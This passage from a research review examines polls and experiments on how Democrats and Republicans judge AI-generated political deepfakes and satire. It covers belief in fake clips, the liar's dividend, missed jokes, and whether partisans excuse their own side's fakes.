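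These totals limit how far the parties can disagree. If Democrats and Republicans each make up at least a third of likely voters, the gap between them on the undisclosed video can be no more than about 15 points, compared with 53 to 58 for Trump's videos. Even if the remaining 5% all belonged to one party, about 85% of that party would still call the undisclosed video unacceptable.

But the question leaves out details that make real cases hard to judge. It names no party or candidate, so respondents can imagine their own politician as the victim. It also doesn't distinguish a lifelike forgery from an obvious joke. The description covers both the Collins ad, in which an AI-generated Ossoff says he has only seen a farm on Instagram, and a cartoonish parody that no one would believe.

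Voters also want to know when campaigns use AI. In Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), a survey of 1,000 people in May, 73.7% said campaigns should always have to disclose using AI to write, edit or generate messages. Only 8% would require disclosure just for misleading content. About 45% said they would be less likely to support a candidate whose campaign used AI for materials such as websites, ads and canvassing scripts. People often overestimate how much a single fact would change their vote, and partisans may well forgive their own candidate, so this last result is better evidence that people dislike the practice than that it loses votes.

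A Scripps News/Talker Research poll asked voters whether AI ads had fooled them. On 14 October, Rafferty (2026, *40% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign*) reported that 40% said yes, and an updated version of the story about an hour later raised the figure to 43% (Rafferty, 2026, *43% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign*). Either number could be too low, because voters can only report deceptions they have since discovered. It could also be too high if some voters now wrongly suspect real ads. The overall figure is of little use for measuring the effect of partisan identity because it combines voters from both parties and ads against both, which could hide a pattern in which each side mostly falls for fakes of the other.

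### The people who make the ads

Among political consultants, who help produce campaign content, 20% of Republicans, 11% of Democrats and 6% of nonpartisans thought it ethical to produce an ad with AI "from beginning to end" without disclosing it, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). With disclosure, the figures were 68%, 56% and 41%.

FiftyPlusOne dates the survey to 2026, but the figures match those in the AAPC Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2025), based on interviews with 200 current and lapsed AAPC members between 22 April and 4 May 2025. Weighting the figures by the number of consultants in each group gives that survey's totals of 14% without disclosure and 58% with it. The sample included about 80 Republicans and 88 Democrats, so 20% of Republicans against 11% of Democrats means roughly 16 people against 10.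 The margin of error on this 9-point difference is about 11 points. The question also doesn't specify what the ad shows, so a consultant could approve of an ad with AI-generated scenery and narration but strongly object to a fake of an opponent.

The follow-up, AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), includes a better question. It describes an AI recording of a candidate reading aloud a quote that the candidate had given only in print. The scenario resembles the Talarico ad but leaves out the invented comments that made the ad most misleading. The ad came out during the survey of 213 consultants, which ran from 7 to 15 March. If the campaign did not disclose the AI, 19% of Republicans and 13% of Democrats called the recording ethical, while 68% and 81% called it unethical. With disclosure, 48% and 45% called it ethical.

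The question names no party, so the 13-point difference in calling the undisclosed recording unethical looks like a difference in strictness. It only just exceeds its margin of error, and at least part of it may reflect familiarity with AI tools rather than party. Republican consultants were more likely to use AI every day (64% to 49%), and 17% of all daily users accepted the undisclosed recording, against 10% of other consultants. The published figures do not separate the effect of party from that of familiarity.

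### Distrust of the news media

Labarre and Christoffersen (2026), in *Synthetic Campaign Communication and Election Confidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,003 US adults and then 1,059 others during and after the 2024 election. They asked how much synthetic campaign material people thought they had encountered and how much of it they would tolerate from candidates. People who were more familiar with technology tolerated less of it, and people who distrusted professional news media tolerated more.

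Consultants and voters may differ because familiarity with AI means different things to them. Consultants who use AI daily are judging their own trade, while voters who understand the technology may be better at imagining how a campaign could use it on them.

The link with media distrust could explain why the parties differ without any target effect. Republicans have tended to distrust the news media more than Democrats in recent years. If distrust makes people more tolerant of synthetic material whoever it attacks, Republicans would be more lenient towards fakes of both parties, as in the strictness pattern in the earlier table. But distrust could also be part of partisan identity. Someone who hears Republican politicians denounce the press every day may learn from them both to distrust journalists and to enjoy the videos that journalists condemn. These correlations come from two separate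 samples, so they cannot show whether individuals who lost trust in the news then became more tolerant.

Labarre and Christoffersen also found that confidence in elections had no independent link with tolerance of synthetic material. Hahl and colleagues' theory holds that people who see a crisis of legitimacy warm to politicians who openly break the rules, so such people might be expected to doubt election results and also tolerate more synthetic material. The finding is only mild evidence against the theory, because doubting the vote count is different from thinking that the establishment governs for someone else, and distrust of the media may be closer to what Hahl and colleagues had in mind. Confidence in elections was lower among people who believed they had seen more synthetic material, but people who already distrust elections may also be quicker to suspect that an ad is fake.

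### Condemning AI content and judging a clip

In the October 2025 poll that showed respondents Trump's videos, YouGov also found that Americans disapproved of online videos made with AI tools by 62% to 23%. Dislike of the technology crosses party lines outside politics too. Gallup found that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans opposed using AI to create people or voices in business advertising. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios that distrust of AI was the one thing the right and left seemed to agree on.

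That agreement is a poor guide to how people judge a clip. YouGov's *Acceptability of Presidential Actions* (2026), a February survey of 2,255 adult citizens, asked respondents to rate a random 20 of 40 things a president might do. "Posting content about real events that has been altered by AI" was unacceptable to 74% and acceptable to 10%. No other action, including defying the Supreme Court, had a higher share calling it unacceptable. Republicans made up about a third of the weighted sample, so even if that 10% were all Republicans, only about a third of Republicans would have found it acceptable. Yet between 42% and 48% of Republicans approved of Trump posting each of the three videos.

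Some of this difference is reasonable. The clip of Trump flying over a crowd with a load of sewage is a fantasy, and a person can object to doctored footage of real events without objecting to fantasies. Respondents asked a general question probably also think of the worst examples, such as a forged confession on the eve of an election. When they judge a particular clip, they may consider who posted it, whom it targets and whether it is a joke, and any of these can persuade them that it doesn't belong to the category they condemned.

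The Yahoo/YouGov poll measured both general and case-specific judgments on another subject, the redrawing of electoral districts to help one party. Only 5% of Democrats favoured the practice in general and 73% opposed it, but 62% approved of Newsom's plan to do it in California. Among Republicans, 23% favoured it in general and 56% supported Trump's push for it in Texas. Democrats could say that Newsom was only responding to Texas, and they may have been right. People can defend AI clips in a similar way by calling them satire. A Republican can agree with the 95% who reject fake videos of opponents and still defend the Collins ad as a spoof that the rule was never meant to cover.

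## Experiments on whether viewers believe a clip or recognise a joke

Few people who saw Trump's fighter-jet video can have thought it was real footage. When a clip is lifelike, though, some people who seem lenient towards their own side's fakes may have been fooled by them. Experimenters can test for this directly because they know which clips are fake and can randomly choose who sees them.

### A fake scandal for Elizabeth Warren

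In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) recruited a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020. They hired a professional impersonator of Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had sought the Democratic presidential nomination that year, to perform several invented scandals. Industry partners helped turn the performances into deepfakes. According to Price (2021), in *How powerful are deepfakes in spreading misinformation?*, Warren calls Joe Biden a paedophile in one and retreats from her position on student debt in another.

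Each respondent scrolled through a mock Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic primary. Some feeds also contained one of the scandals, as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text headline or a comedy skit that made clear the woman was an impersonator. Others contained a real attack ad against Warren, or nothing extra. The video and the text each deceived 42% of the people who saw them, and the audio deceived 44% of those who heard it, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*.

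The video also lowered Warren's ratings by about 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, according to the 2021 preprint, which Nieman Lab quotes. The drop was 2.9 points larger than with text (p = 0.06) and 2.6 points larger than with audio (p = 0.09). Neither difference was statistically significant, but video may have had a slightly larger effect that the experiment was too small to confirm.

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe the Warren scandals, whatever the format. This is consistent with people being more likely to believe fakes about the other party, but every fake in this experiment attacked a Democrat, so Republicans might have been just as ready to believe an invented scandal about one of their own senators.

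### Real clips divided the parties more than fakes

In the second experiment, the same respondents watched eight news videos and said which were real. The fakes varied in quality and in the politician they showed. Only 21% spotted a deepfake of Hillary Clinton making a bland point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% spotted one of Trump announcing his resignation. The Trump video may have been easier to spot because anyone following the news would have known that the president had not resigned. People who knew a lot about politics did better than others, but they had been no better at spotting the fake Warren in the feed. Their knowledge seems to have helped only when they were asked to look for fakes, and people scrolling through social media usually aren't looking for them.

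Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on the fakes but disagreed much more about some of the real clips. For three of those clips, the table gives the share of each party that accepted the clip as real. The published figures come from Washington University in St. Louis, where Lucas works, and the preprint figures come from Nieman Lab.

| Real clip | Democrats, published | Republicans, published | Democrats, preprint | Republicans, preprint |
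|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, overheard, hinting to Russia's president at a deal after the election | 20% | 50% | 22% | 58% |
| Trump getting the name of Apple's Tim Cook wrong | not given | not given | 87% | 51% |
| Trump urging caution over COVID-19 | 58% | 81% | 60% | 82% |

The first two clips each embarrass a different party, so they give a rough estimate of the target effect, this time for disbelief. In the preprint, 78% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans did not accept the Obama clip, compared with 13% and 49% for the Cook clip. The target effect is 65 points for Democrats (78 − 13) and only 7 for Republicans (49 − 42), which looks like bias in one party.

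It probably isn't, because the two clips may not be equally believable. The same four percentages would appear if both parties had a target effect of 36 points and everyone found the Obama clip 29 points harder to accept. That seems plausible, because hinting at a deal with Russia's president is more serious than getting an executive's name wrong. Averaged across the two clips, the parties were equally sceptical, at 45.5% each.

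Barari and colleagues attribute these gaps to motivated reasoning, but news habits could explain some of them just as well. The real clips had been circulating for months or years, and a Republican who watched conservative channels had probably seen the Obama clip many times. They argue that left- and right-leaning outlets had both covered these events, so everyone should have recognised them. But one channel can mention a clip once while another replays it for years. Few respondents could have seen the researchers' own fakes before, and the parties hardly differed in their judgments of those. Familiarity would produce this pattern, whereas party loyalty should have affected judgments of the fakes too.

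Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab suggests another reading, that committed partisans may have been judging whether a video gave a fair picture as well as whether it was authentic. A Democrat might know that Trump really gave the COVID-19 speech and still object that it misrepresents how he handled the pandemic. If some respondents answered "fake" when they meant "misleading", the figures overstate how often partisans got the facts wrong.

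### Better fakes since 2020

Barari and colleagues needed a professional impersonator and industry partners to make a convincing fake in 2020. Researchers with fewer resources made much cruder clips. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that ran from 2021 to 2023. The researchers animated still photographs of Biden, used a phone app for his voice and cropped the result to 256 by 256 pixels. The AI Talarico in the NRSC's March 2026 ad is far more lifelike.

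For *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026) had students make AI videos with publicly available tools. They told 632 participants that the study was about how people form opinions, then showed each of them a real or an AI-generated video arguing for or against an invented ballot measure on housing assistance. They revealed only afterwards that the video might be fake. Of those who had seen an AI video, 16.4% identified it correctly and 58.7% thought it was real. That detection rate was significantly lower than in the same research group's 2024 study, according to TechBuzz News (2026).

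Across the genuine and deepfake videos together, 56.5% of guesses were "real" and 19.3% were "deepfake". If half the participants saw each kind, about 54% of those who watched a genuine video thought it was real and 22% thought it was fake, which means viewers suspected the genuine videos slightly more often than the deepfakes.

This makes the 2020 comparison of video with text less reliable. Footage of a face may be more persuasive than a headline, but visible flaws may have cancelled that advantage in 2020. Later results are mixed. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025), a study of 2,085 participants, found that fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal did substantial damage to a politician's reputation, while text-only fakes did not. For *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, Gillian Murphy and colleagues asked a first-year undergraduate to make political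 deepfakes quickly with easily available tools. The fakes planted false memories in some of the 443 participants but, according to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, "may not beat plain text misinformation".

The effect on partisan disagreement could be larger. A smeared mouth or a robotic voice is evidence that viewers in both parties can notice. Once those flaws are gone, viewers have to rely on what they already think of the speaker, which differs by party. Fakes might then divide Democrats and Republicans as much as the real Obama and Cook clips did. Amacher and colleagues found no such division, since Democrats, Republicans and independents all identified the AI videos at rates of 15% to 19%. But they had deliberately chosen an issue that would not stir strong feelings, which gave party loyalty little chance to affect viewers' judgments.

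### Damage without belief

A viewer can reject a clip as fake and still think less of the politician in it. Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues tested this in 2021 on more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants saw either a genuine political speech or a deepfake. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic Speaker of the House, sympathising with the rioters who broke into the Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme anti-immigrant speech. The researchers questioned everyone three times within a week.

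Participants found the fakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, yet their opinions of both politicians fell. These are averages, so the people who were fooled could account for the whole drop, but the researchers' fact-checks make that unlikely. Reading a fact-check made participants believe the footage even less, but it did not repair the politicians' reputations, which it should have done if the damage had depended on belief. Dan, however, found that journalists' fact-checks reduced the harm from fake scandals, perhaps because her participants had believed more of what they saw and so there was more to correct.

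The drop was largest among people who had supported the politician. Opponents had given such low ratings at the start that they had little room to go lower, so this doesn't show that supporters are more impressionable. Both scripts were also unusual in having a politician say things that their own supporters would hate. An attack ad normally exaggerates faults that opponents already see, as the invented lines in the Talarico ad do, and supporters may find that sort of fake easier to dismiss.

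The fakes in the experiment harmed politicians even among an audience that mostly saw through them, which weakens the common defence that nobody would believe an obvious fake. The harm was usually brief and had largely faded by the end of the week. Seeing the video twice increased the harm among American participants, which matters more for a clip that supporters share for weeks than for one that disappears in a day.

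### What viewers expect a politician to say

Pelosi praising rioters was hard to believe because it was so unlike her. Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025), in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?*, compared a more plausible Pelosi deepfake, in which she called for the parties to come closer together, with two less plausible ones, in which she attacked her own party or praised the other. They then asked people to write down their thoughts, without mentioning credibility, and analysed 601 responses. People who distrusted the implausible fakes often questioned the footage, while those who distrusted the plausible one mostly said that Pelosi was insincere. If viewers were asked only whether a video was "credible", those who thought the clip was fake would give the same answer as those who thought Pelosi was a hypocrite, as many of her opponents presumably do.

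Tenhundfeld and colleagues removed uncertainty about authenticity by labelling about 50 short clips of Biden "actual video" or "Deepfake". They showed the clips to 204 people and later asked which kind of clip each statement had come from. Participants remembered 93.8% of the fakes as fake and 84.2% of the real clips as real.

Republicans found the fake statements more believable than Democrats did. On a scale where higher numbers meant more believable, they rated Biden's supposed remark that Americans should wear masks until at least 2023 at 3.4, against 2.8 from Democrats. For a threat to jail owners of AR-15 rifles who refused to give them up, the scores were 2.6 and 1.8. Still, Republicans remembered the labels at least as well as Democrats. According to the paper's abstract, they remembered them better, but the difference in the results was not significant (p = 0.21). Disliking Biden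 did predict better memory for the fakes. Tenhundfeld and colleagues explain this with a theory of persuasion in which people examine a message more carefully when they distrust its source.

So a Republican could think it quite likely that Biden would say such a thing and still remember that he hadn't. That is encouraging, but the participants were 21.6 years old on average, many were students, and the label appeared directly below each clip, whereas the label on the Talarico ad was in a corner.

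### Dismissing real footage as fake

Viewers can also mistake a real video for a fake. When people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on camera can claim the video is fake, a benefit that the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the liar's dividend. Someone who believes the denial may accuse an honest poster of deception, and Barari and colleagues' results on real clips suggest that people would do this more readily when the embarrassed politician is from their own party.

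Deepfakes may make people less sure what is real, which liars can exploit. Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media* describes an experiment with a deepfake of Obama insulting Trump that ended by revealing that the video was fake. People who saw versions without the ending were no more likely to believe that Obama had said the words, but 36% of them could not tell whether the video was real, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full version.

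Early evidence that politicians can benefit from this uncertainty was stronger for text than for video. *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports that in several studies, politicians gained support across the political spectrum by falsely calling a real scandal fake. These claims were less persuasive when the evidence of the scandal was a video.

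Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, suspected that familiarity had affected the results of earlier video experiments, because participants already knew some of the footage. In early 2024 they showed 182 German-speaking participants real footage of one of two American politicians whom few Germans would recognise. The footage showed either Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, or Robin Comey, a Democratic state representative in Connecticut, slurring their words. The researchers asked participants to imagine seeing the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

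Participants rated the leadership ability of both Phelan and Comey higher when they denied the video than when they apologised. On a seven-point scale, Phelan scored 4.39 after a denial and 2.97 after an apology, and Comey scored 4.07 and 3.01. Participants were also more inclined to think the footage was manipulated after a denial. Even when Phelan apologised, which implied the video was real, the average participant was undecided about whether it was authentic.

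Part of this gain probably reflects the harm done by apologising rather than a reward for lying. The researchers had no group that read no statement, so they could only compare a denial with an apology, and an apology for being drunk at work confirms the accusation. Their analysis supports this. Denying the video raised leadership ratings by 1.22 points compared with apologising, and only 0.20 of that came through a stronger belief that the video was fake.

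Grohmann and colleagues found no sign that the denial worked better for one politician than for the other, but their participants had no loyalty to an American party. A Texas Republican watching Phelan, or a Connecticut Democrat watching Comey, might accept the denial more easily. Testing that would require American viewers from both parties and a group that hears no response from the politician.

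### Missing the joke

According to the preprint on the Warren experiment, 30% of the people who saw the comedy skit thought it more likely real than not, compared with 47% for the deepfake. The skit openly showed that the performer was an impersonator, so those viewers missed or ignored a fairly plain signal.

Politics can affect who misses a joke. On the television show *The Colbert Report*, the liberal comedian Stephen Colbert played a conservative pundit, and Heather LaMarre and colleagues studied how viewers understood him. In *Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news*, Poulsen, Bond and Garrett summarise the finding that many conservatives took him for a conservative who was mocking liberals. They suggest that people dislike seeing their own group ridiculed and can avoid the discomfort by reading the ridicule as support. Colbert's deadpan persona made that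 easy. Viewers could also misread an AI image of Newsom wearing a crown, because those who don't recognise the imitation of Trump's style will see only a vain governor.

Poulsen and colleagues' own study covered a much wider range of material, using a 2019 panel that asked Americans every two weeks about the most widely shared political stories. They analysed the answers of 480 Democrats and Republicans. Of the 120 falsehoods in the panel, 48 came from satirical news, including the claim that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had pretended not to speak English to avoid questions about her climate plan. Respondents saw only a plain statement of each claim, with no picture, source or punchline.

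On average, 7% of people called a satirical claim "definitely true", compared with 9% for other falsehoods. About 16% said this of the most widely believed satirical claim. Some people probably gave this answer to show support for a party. In another study by the same team, about 4% called false statements that the researchers had made up "definitely true". Sincere belief in the average satirical claim was therefore rare, but a few jokes fooled a noticeable share of people.

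Republicans believed falsehoods more than Democrats did, by about 0.24 points on a four-point scale. Because satire made up 40% of the items, the published estimates imply a gap of roughly 0.33 for ordinary falsehoods and 0.11 for claims that began as satire. Respondents also tended to believe claims that helped their own party (Democrats, for example, tended to believe false stories that hurt Republicans), but this tendency more or less disappeared when the claim came from satire.

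Poulsen and colleagues speculate that people find jokes funnier when the jokes flatter their own politics, and that people who find a claim funny are more likely to recognise it as a joke. If they are right, a Republican who calls the Collins ad satire and a Democrat who calls it deception may both be honestly describing what they saw, since the Republican laughed at the Instagram line and so knew it was a joke. The study can't establish this, because the researchers did not assign anyone to see the original jokes and don't know who had seen them. It also gives little support to the idea that people miss jokes at their own party's expense, as respondents were no more or less likely to reject a claim that hurt their party when it came from satire.

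People were more likely to believe false stories that had more likes, shares and comments on Facebook, and this link was stronger for satire. Once a satirical story had around 50,000 of these reactions, people no longer doubted it more than other falsehoods. Perhaps jokes lose their context as they spread, or believable jokes spread further. Satirical video may mislead fewer people, because satirical television often has audience laughter to mark the punchline. But AI clips made to look like an official statement, as the Ossoff ad was, have no such laughter.

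### A test with both parties as targets

In American experiments with fake clips of politicians, the target was nearly always a Democrat. Barari and colleagues' first experiment used Warren, Tenhundfeld and colleagues used Biden, and two other experiments used Speaker Pelosi. Researchers therefore can't tell whether Republicans believe such fakes because of the target's party or because they believe more falsehoods in general, as they seem to have done in the 2019 panel. Barari and colleagues' second experiment included politicians from both parties, but its sharpest partisan differences were over real footage.

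The experiments also used a narrow range of material, mostly lifelike fakes built to damage a politician. Wack and colleagues, however, found that most political deepfakes are not meant to mislead anyone, and that some aim to teach viewers about deepfakes. None of the experiments described here varied the target's party in satirical AI clips, which would be the most direct test of whether partisans see the same joke differently.

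Such a test would need clips of a Democrat and a Republican who are about equally well known, each in a deadpan version and a broadly comic one. Viewers would answer separately whether the event happened, whether the maker was joking and whether the clip was acceptable. The researchers could also tell a random half of the viewers that the clip was AI-made satire. If the partisan gap shrank among those viewers, missed jokes would explain part of it. If it stayed the same size, the researchers would have to look instead at what viewers are willing to excuse.

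## Experiments on whether people condemn deception by their own side

People can excuse a fake only after recognising it as one. To study these excuses, researchers therefore need participants who know what a politician did, and they must vary the politician's party.

Some of this work involves no AI. In 2018 the communication scholar David Clementson reported an experiment in which 618 American partisans watched a news interview with a politician, who either answered every question or dodged one. Clementson labelled the politician a Democrat for some viewers and a Republican for others. Partisans rated him as more deceptive when he was labelled a member of the other party, whether or not he had dodged a question.

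Partisans disagreed about the politician's honesty even in the version where he evaded nothing, so they were probably using his party to judge his honesty in general, not only forgiving evasions by their own side. That could be loyalty, but viewers who sincerely think the other party's politicians lie more often would also distrust a straight answer from one of them. Dodges are easy to miss in a fluent interview, which gives viewers more reason to rely on the party label.

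In 2024, Jungherr and colleagues ran three studies of AI in campaigns, with more than 7,600 American participants. They described what campaigns were doing and asked people what they thought of it, which left participants much less room to disagree about what had happened.

### How much of the objection is to deception

The first study was a survey of 1,199 people in April 2024. Respondents read short descriptions of campaign tasks, drawn at random from a list of 15, and rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that "This AI use is not how political campaigns should act". The table counts every answer above the midpoint as agreement.

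| What the campaign uses AI for | Not how campaigns should act | Worries me a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Fake social media posts from invented supporters | 70% | 76% |
| Deepfakes that flatter its own candidate | 69% | 72% |
| Deepfakes that show an opponent in a bad light | 68% | 72% |
| Funny or fantastical pictures of its own candidate | 57% | 56% |
| Writing emails, speeches and policy documents | 55% | 63% |
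| Transcribing meetings and speeches | 53% | 54% |
| Planning which homes volunteers visit | 48% | 50% |

Each person rated only some of the tasks, so the 68% for hostile deepfakes comes from 482 people and has a margin of error of about 4 points. It is well below the 95% of likely voters who called such a video unacceptable in the political consultants' poll. The gap may be partly because the seven-point scale let people give a neutral answer. The consultants' question was also more concrete, since it described an opponent saying something they never said.

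Respondents objected as much to flattering deepfakes, which need not have a target, as to hostile ones, so harm to an opponent can't have been their main complaint. They objected only about 11 points less to funny pictures, and nearly half objected to AI planning a volunteer's walking route. Much of the 68% therefore looks like general dislike of AI in campaigns, with deception adding perhaps 10 to 20 points. People who thought AI posed greater risks to society also saw every type of use as a greater violation of norms.

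The funny pictures are the survey items most similar to Wack and colleagues' fanfakes. The survey did not include a humorous fake of an opponent, such as Newsom's video of Trump officials in handcuffs, so it can't show how much humor reduces condemnation of fakes that target opponents.

### What partisans thought of their own party's fakes

In the largest of the three studies, from June 2024, Jungherr and colleagues recruited Democrats, Republicans and independents, about 1,480 of each. A third of each group read nothing. Another third read a paragraph saying that Democratic candidates were using AI to create videos of their opponents making controversial statements or behaving questionably. The rest read the same paragraph about Republican candidates. Both versions described the videos as "pure fiction".

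Everyone then answered the same questions. The table shows how far the answers of participants who read a paragraph differed from those of participants who read nothing. Answers were on a scale from 1 to 7, except support for a ban on AI, which is given in percentage points. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant. The figures come from the appendices to Jungherr and colleagues' 2025 preprint.

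| | Democrats reading about Democrats | Democrats reading about Republicans | Republicans reading about Republicans | Republicans reading about Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI "is not how political campaigns should act" | +0.56 | +0.84 | +0.23 | +0.54 |
| Worry about AI in campaigns | +0.68 | +1.02 | +0.06* | +0.43 |
| Rating of the party responsible | −0.12* | −0.08* | +0.14* | −0.02* |
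| Belief that elections are fair | −0.16* | −0.21 | +0.03* | +0.09* |
| Support for an immediate ban on powerful AI | +7 | +12 | 0* | +5* |

In the top row, condemnation rose in both parties among people reading about their own party, which suggests that partisans do not simply excuse their own side. The rise among Republicans was small, with a confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.47.

Condemnation rose more when the other party was responsible than when people's own party was, by 0.28 points among Democrats and 0.31 among Republicans. Jungherr and colleagues compare each group only with the people who read nothing, but their published intervals imply a margin of error of roughly 0.2 on each of these gaps, so both are probably real. Partisans seem to disapprove of fakes by either side, but somewhat more of fakes by the other side.

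The two gaps are nearly equal, which resembles the mirror-image pattern described earlier, but the margin of error on the difference between the parties is about 0.3, too large to tell whether that pattern holds. Independents reacted slightly more to Republican fakes (0.62) than to Democratic ones (0.50), which could easily be chance. If people do find Republican fakes slightly worse, the Democrats' gap overstates their bias and the Republicans' gap understates theirs.

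The parties look less alike in proportional terms. Democrats reacted to their own party's fakes about two thirds as strongly as to the other party's, while Republicans reacted less than half as strongly. The absolute difference was about the same in both parties, but it is a larger share of the Republican reaction because Republicans reacted less to either story. Republicans therefore look more lenient only if leniency is measured as a proportion, and their figures are too uncertain to rule out that the two proportions are the same.

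These gaps combine the effect of who posted the fake with the effect of whom it targets, because Democratic candidates who make fakes of their opponents are mostly attacking Republicans. If the two effects have the same direction, as seems likely, the effect of the target alone is smaller than 0.3 points.

### Agreeing with a rule without blaming the party

The statement about how campaigns should act does not mention a party, so a Republican could agree with it after reading about Republican fakes and still think Republican candidates only did it because Democrats started it.

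In the remaining study, with 1,985 participants, answers to this statement depended on which use of AI people had in mind. People who had read nothing averaged about 5.2. The average was 5.8 among those who read that candidates of all parties were making fictional videos of their opponents, 4.2 among those who read that all parties were using AI to personalise messages, and 4.4 among those who read about emails and other routine work. The statement was worded the same each time, so reading about harmless uses apparently reminded people that not all AI is objectionable.

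Some of the own-party condemnation in the partisan experiment may therefore reflect disapproval of fake videos in general rather than of the party's conduct. This can't explain the double standard, because the two paragraphs described the same videos and differed only in the party. But it does make the rise of 0.56 among Democrats weaker evidence of self-criticism. A better question would have been whether the candidates in the story had behaved unacceptably.

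### Why no party lost support

Party ratings are a more direct measure of blame, and they hardly changed. Democrats who read about Democratic fakes rated their party 0.12 points lower on a seven-point scale, and Republicans who read about Republican fakes rated theirs 0.14 points higher. Neither difference was significant.

A non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small to detect an effect. Jungherr and colleagues therefore ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. They decided in advance that the smallest effect that mattered was 0.216 standard deviations in either direction. They then tested separately whether the true effect could be a rise or a fall at least that large. If the data make both implausible, they can conclude that the true effect is smaller than that.

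All 11 nonsignificant rating changes passed the test. For Democrats rating their own party, 0.216 standard deviations is about 0.29 points, so the test ruled out a penalty larger than that. This is about a tenth of the 3.35-point gap between the ratings that Democrats in the group that read nothing gave their own party (5.34) and the Republicans (1.99). A smaller loss, perhaps a quarter of a point, remains possible.

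Condemnation rose by about a third of a standard deviation among Democrats reading about their own party, well above the 0.216 threshold. Among Republicans reading about theirs, it rose by only about an eighth, although the uncertainty around that estimate extends past the threshold. Jungherr and colleagues conclude that partisans disapprove of deceptive AI in principle but won't penalise their own party for it. That describes the Democrats well. It fits the Republicans less well because, although they barely penalised their party, their disapproval also barely rose.

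Opponents did not punish the guilty party either, but Democrats already rated Republicans at about 2 on a scale that starts at 1, so their ratings had little room to fall. Independents are a better test because they started higher, rating the Republican Party 2.71 and the Democratic Party 3.39. Neither rating fell significantly after they read a story about that party's fakes. Campaigns care most about these voters because some of them might change sides.

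The twelfth rating change was significant, but in an odd direction. Republicans who read about Republican fakes rated the *Democratic* Party 0.19 points lower (p = 0.023). With 12 comparisons, the probability of getting at least one p-value that low by chance is about one in four.

It fits with some of the same group's other answers, however. They were no more worried about AI in campaigns than Republicans who had read nothing, and they moved 0.27 points towards favouring innovation over safety in AI regulation, while Democrats who read the same paragraph moved 0.28 points towards safety. (The appendix lists the Republican result as support for the hypothesis that such stories make people favour safety, but higher numbers on that scale mean more emphasis on innovation.) Some Republicans may have responded to an accusation against their party by thinking better of the technology and worse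 of the accusers' side. Jungherr and colleagues did not set out to test this explanation, and it is too uncertain to rely on until someone repeats the experiment.

### What a paragraph leaves out

Participants in these experiments read a few sentences about unnamed candidates instead of watching a fake video. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that this design may underestimate the effect of vivid clips, repeated exposure and news coverage. A fake video of a specific senator could make people angrier, but the senator's opponents might enjoy it, so video could widen the partisan gap as well as increase overall condemnation.

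The description also contained no joke or message, so participants could not excuse the fabrication because it was funny or because they thought its message was true. These are two of the main reasons for leniency that psychologists have proposed, so something else must have produced the double standard of about 0.3 points.

One possibility is that people imagined different videos. Jungherr and colleagues call this use of AI deceptive, but the paragraph people read did not use the word. It described "fictional scenarios" and captivating videos. A Republican reading about Republican candidates might have pictured something like the sewage-dropping jet, and the same person reading about Democrats might have pictured a forged confession. That reader would be applying one standard to two imagined clips, much as Clementson's viewers may have heard different degrees of honesty in one interview.

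In each group, 85% to 92% of participants correctly recalled that the story was about fictional AI videos, and at least 91% recalled which party it accused. They may still not have believed it. The story began "It was recently reported" and gave no source, so partisans could have dismissed it when it accused their own party. Disbelief would keep party ratings steady even if people had not forgiven the deception. It could also explain why stories about the other party had more effect on people's answers.

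Anyone who already assumed that both parties make fakes would also have learned little. Participants rated whole parties, and most people have formed their reasons for liking or disliking a party over years, so a paragraph about a few unnamed candidates adds very little. Ratings of the candidate who posted the video might have dropped much further.

### Fair elections and feelings about the other party

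Seulki Lee-Geiller, a researcher at the University at Albany, studied how perceptions of election fairness change with the party that voters believe is using AI (University at Albany, *Study: Partisan Ties Shape How Voters View Campaign AI*, 2026). Thinking an election is unfair is different from condemning one campaign's tactics. The title of a 2024 preprint, apparently an earlier version of the study, attributes the change in perceptions of electoral integrity to "partisan biases" (listed in Cottin, *Droit électoral*, a collection of links on election law, 2024).

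Jungherr and colleagues' data show much less partisan bias in views of election fairness. Democrats thought elections slightly less fair after reading about fakes by either party, with similar declines for Republican fakes (0.21 points) and Democratic ones (0.16). Republicans' views did not change significantly in either case. Independents' belief in fair elections fell by 0.23 points after they read about Democratic fakes and by a nonsignificant 0.15 after they read about Republican ones. In their published discussion, Jungherr and colleagues write that they saw no immediate decline in perceived fairness. That is true of the study that blamed all parties, but two of the six changes in the partisan experiment were significant declines.

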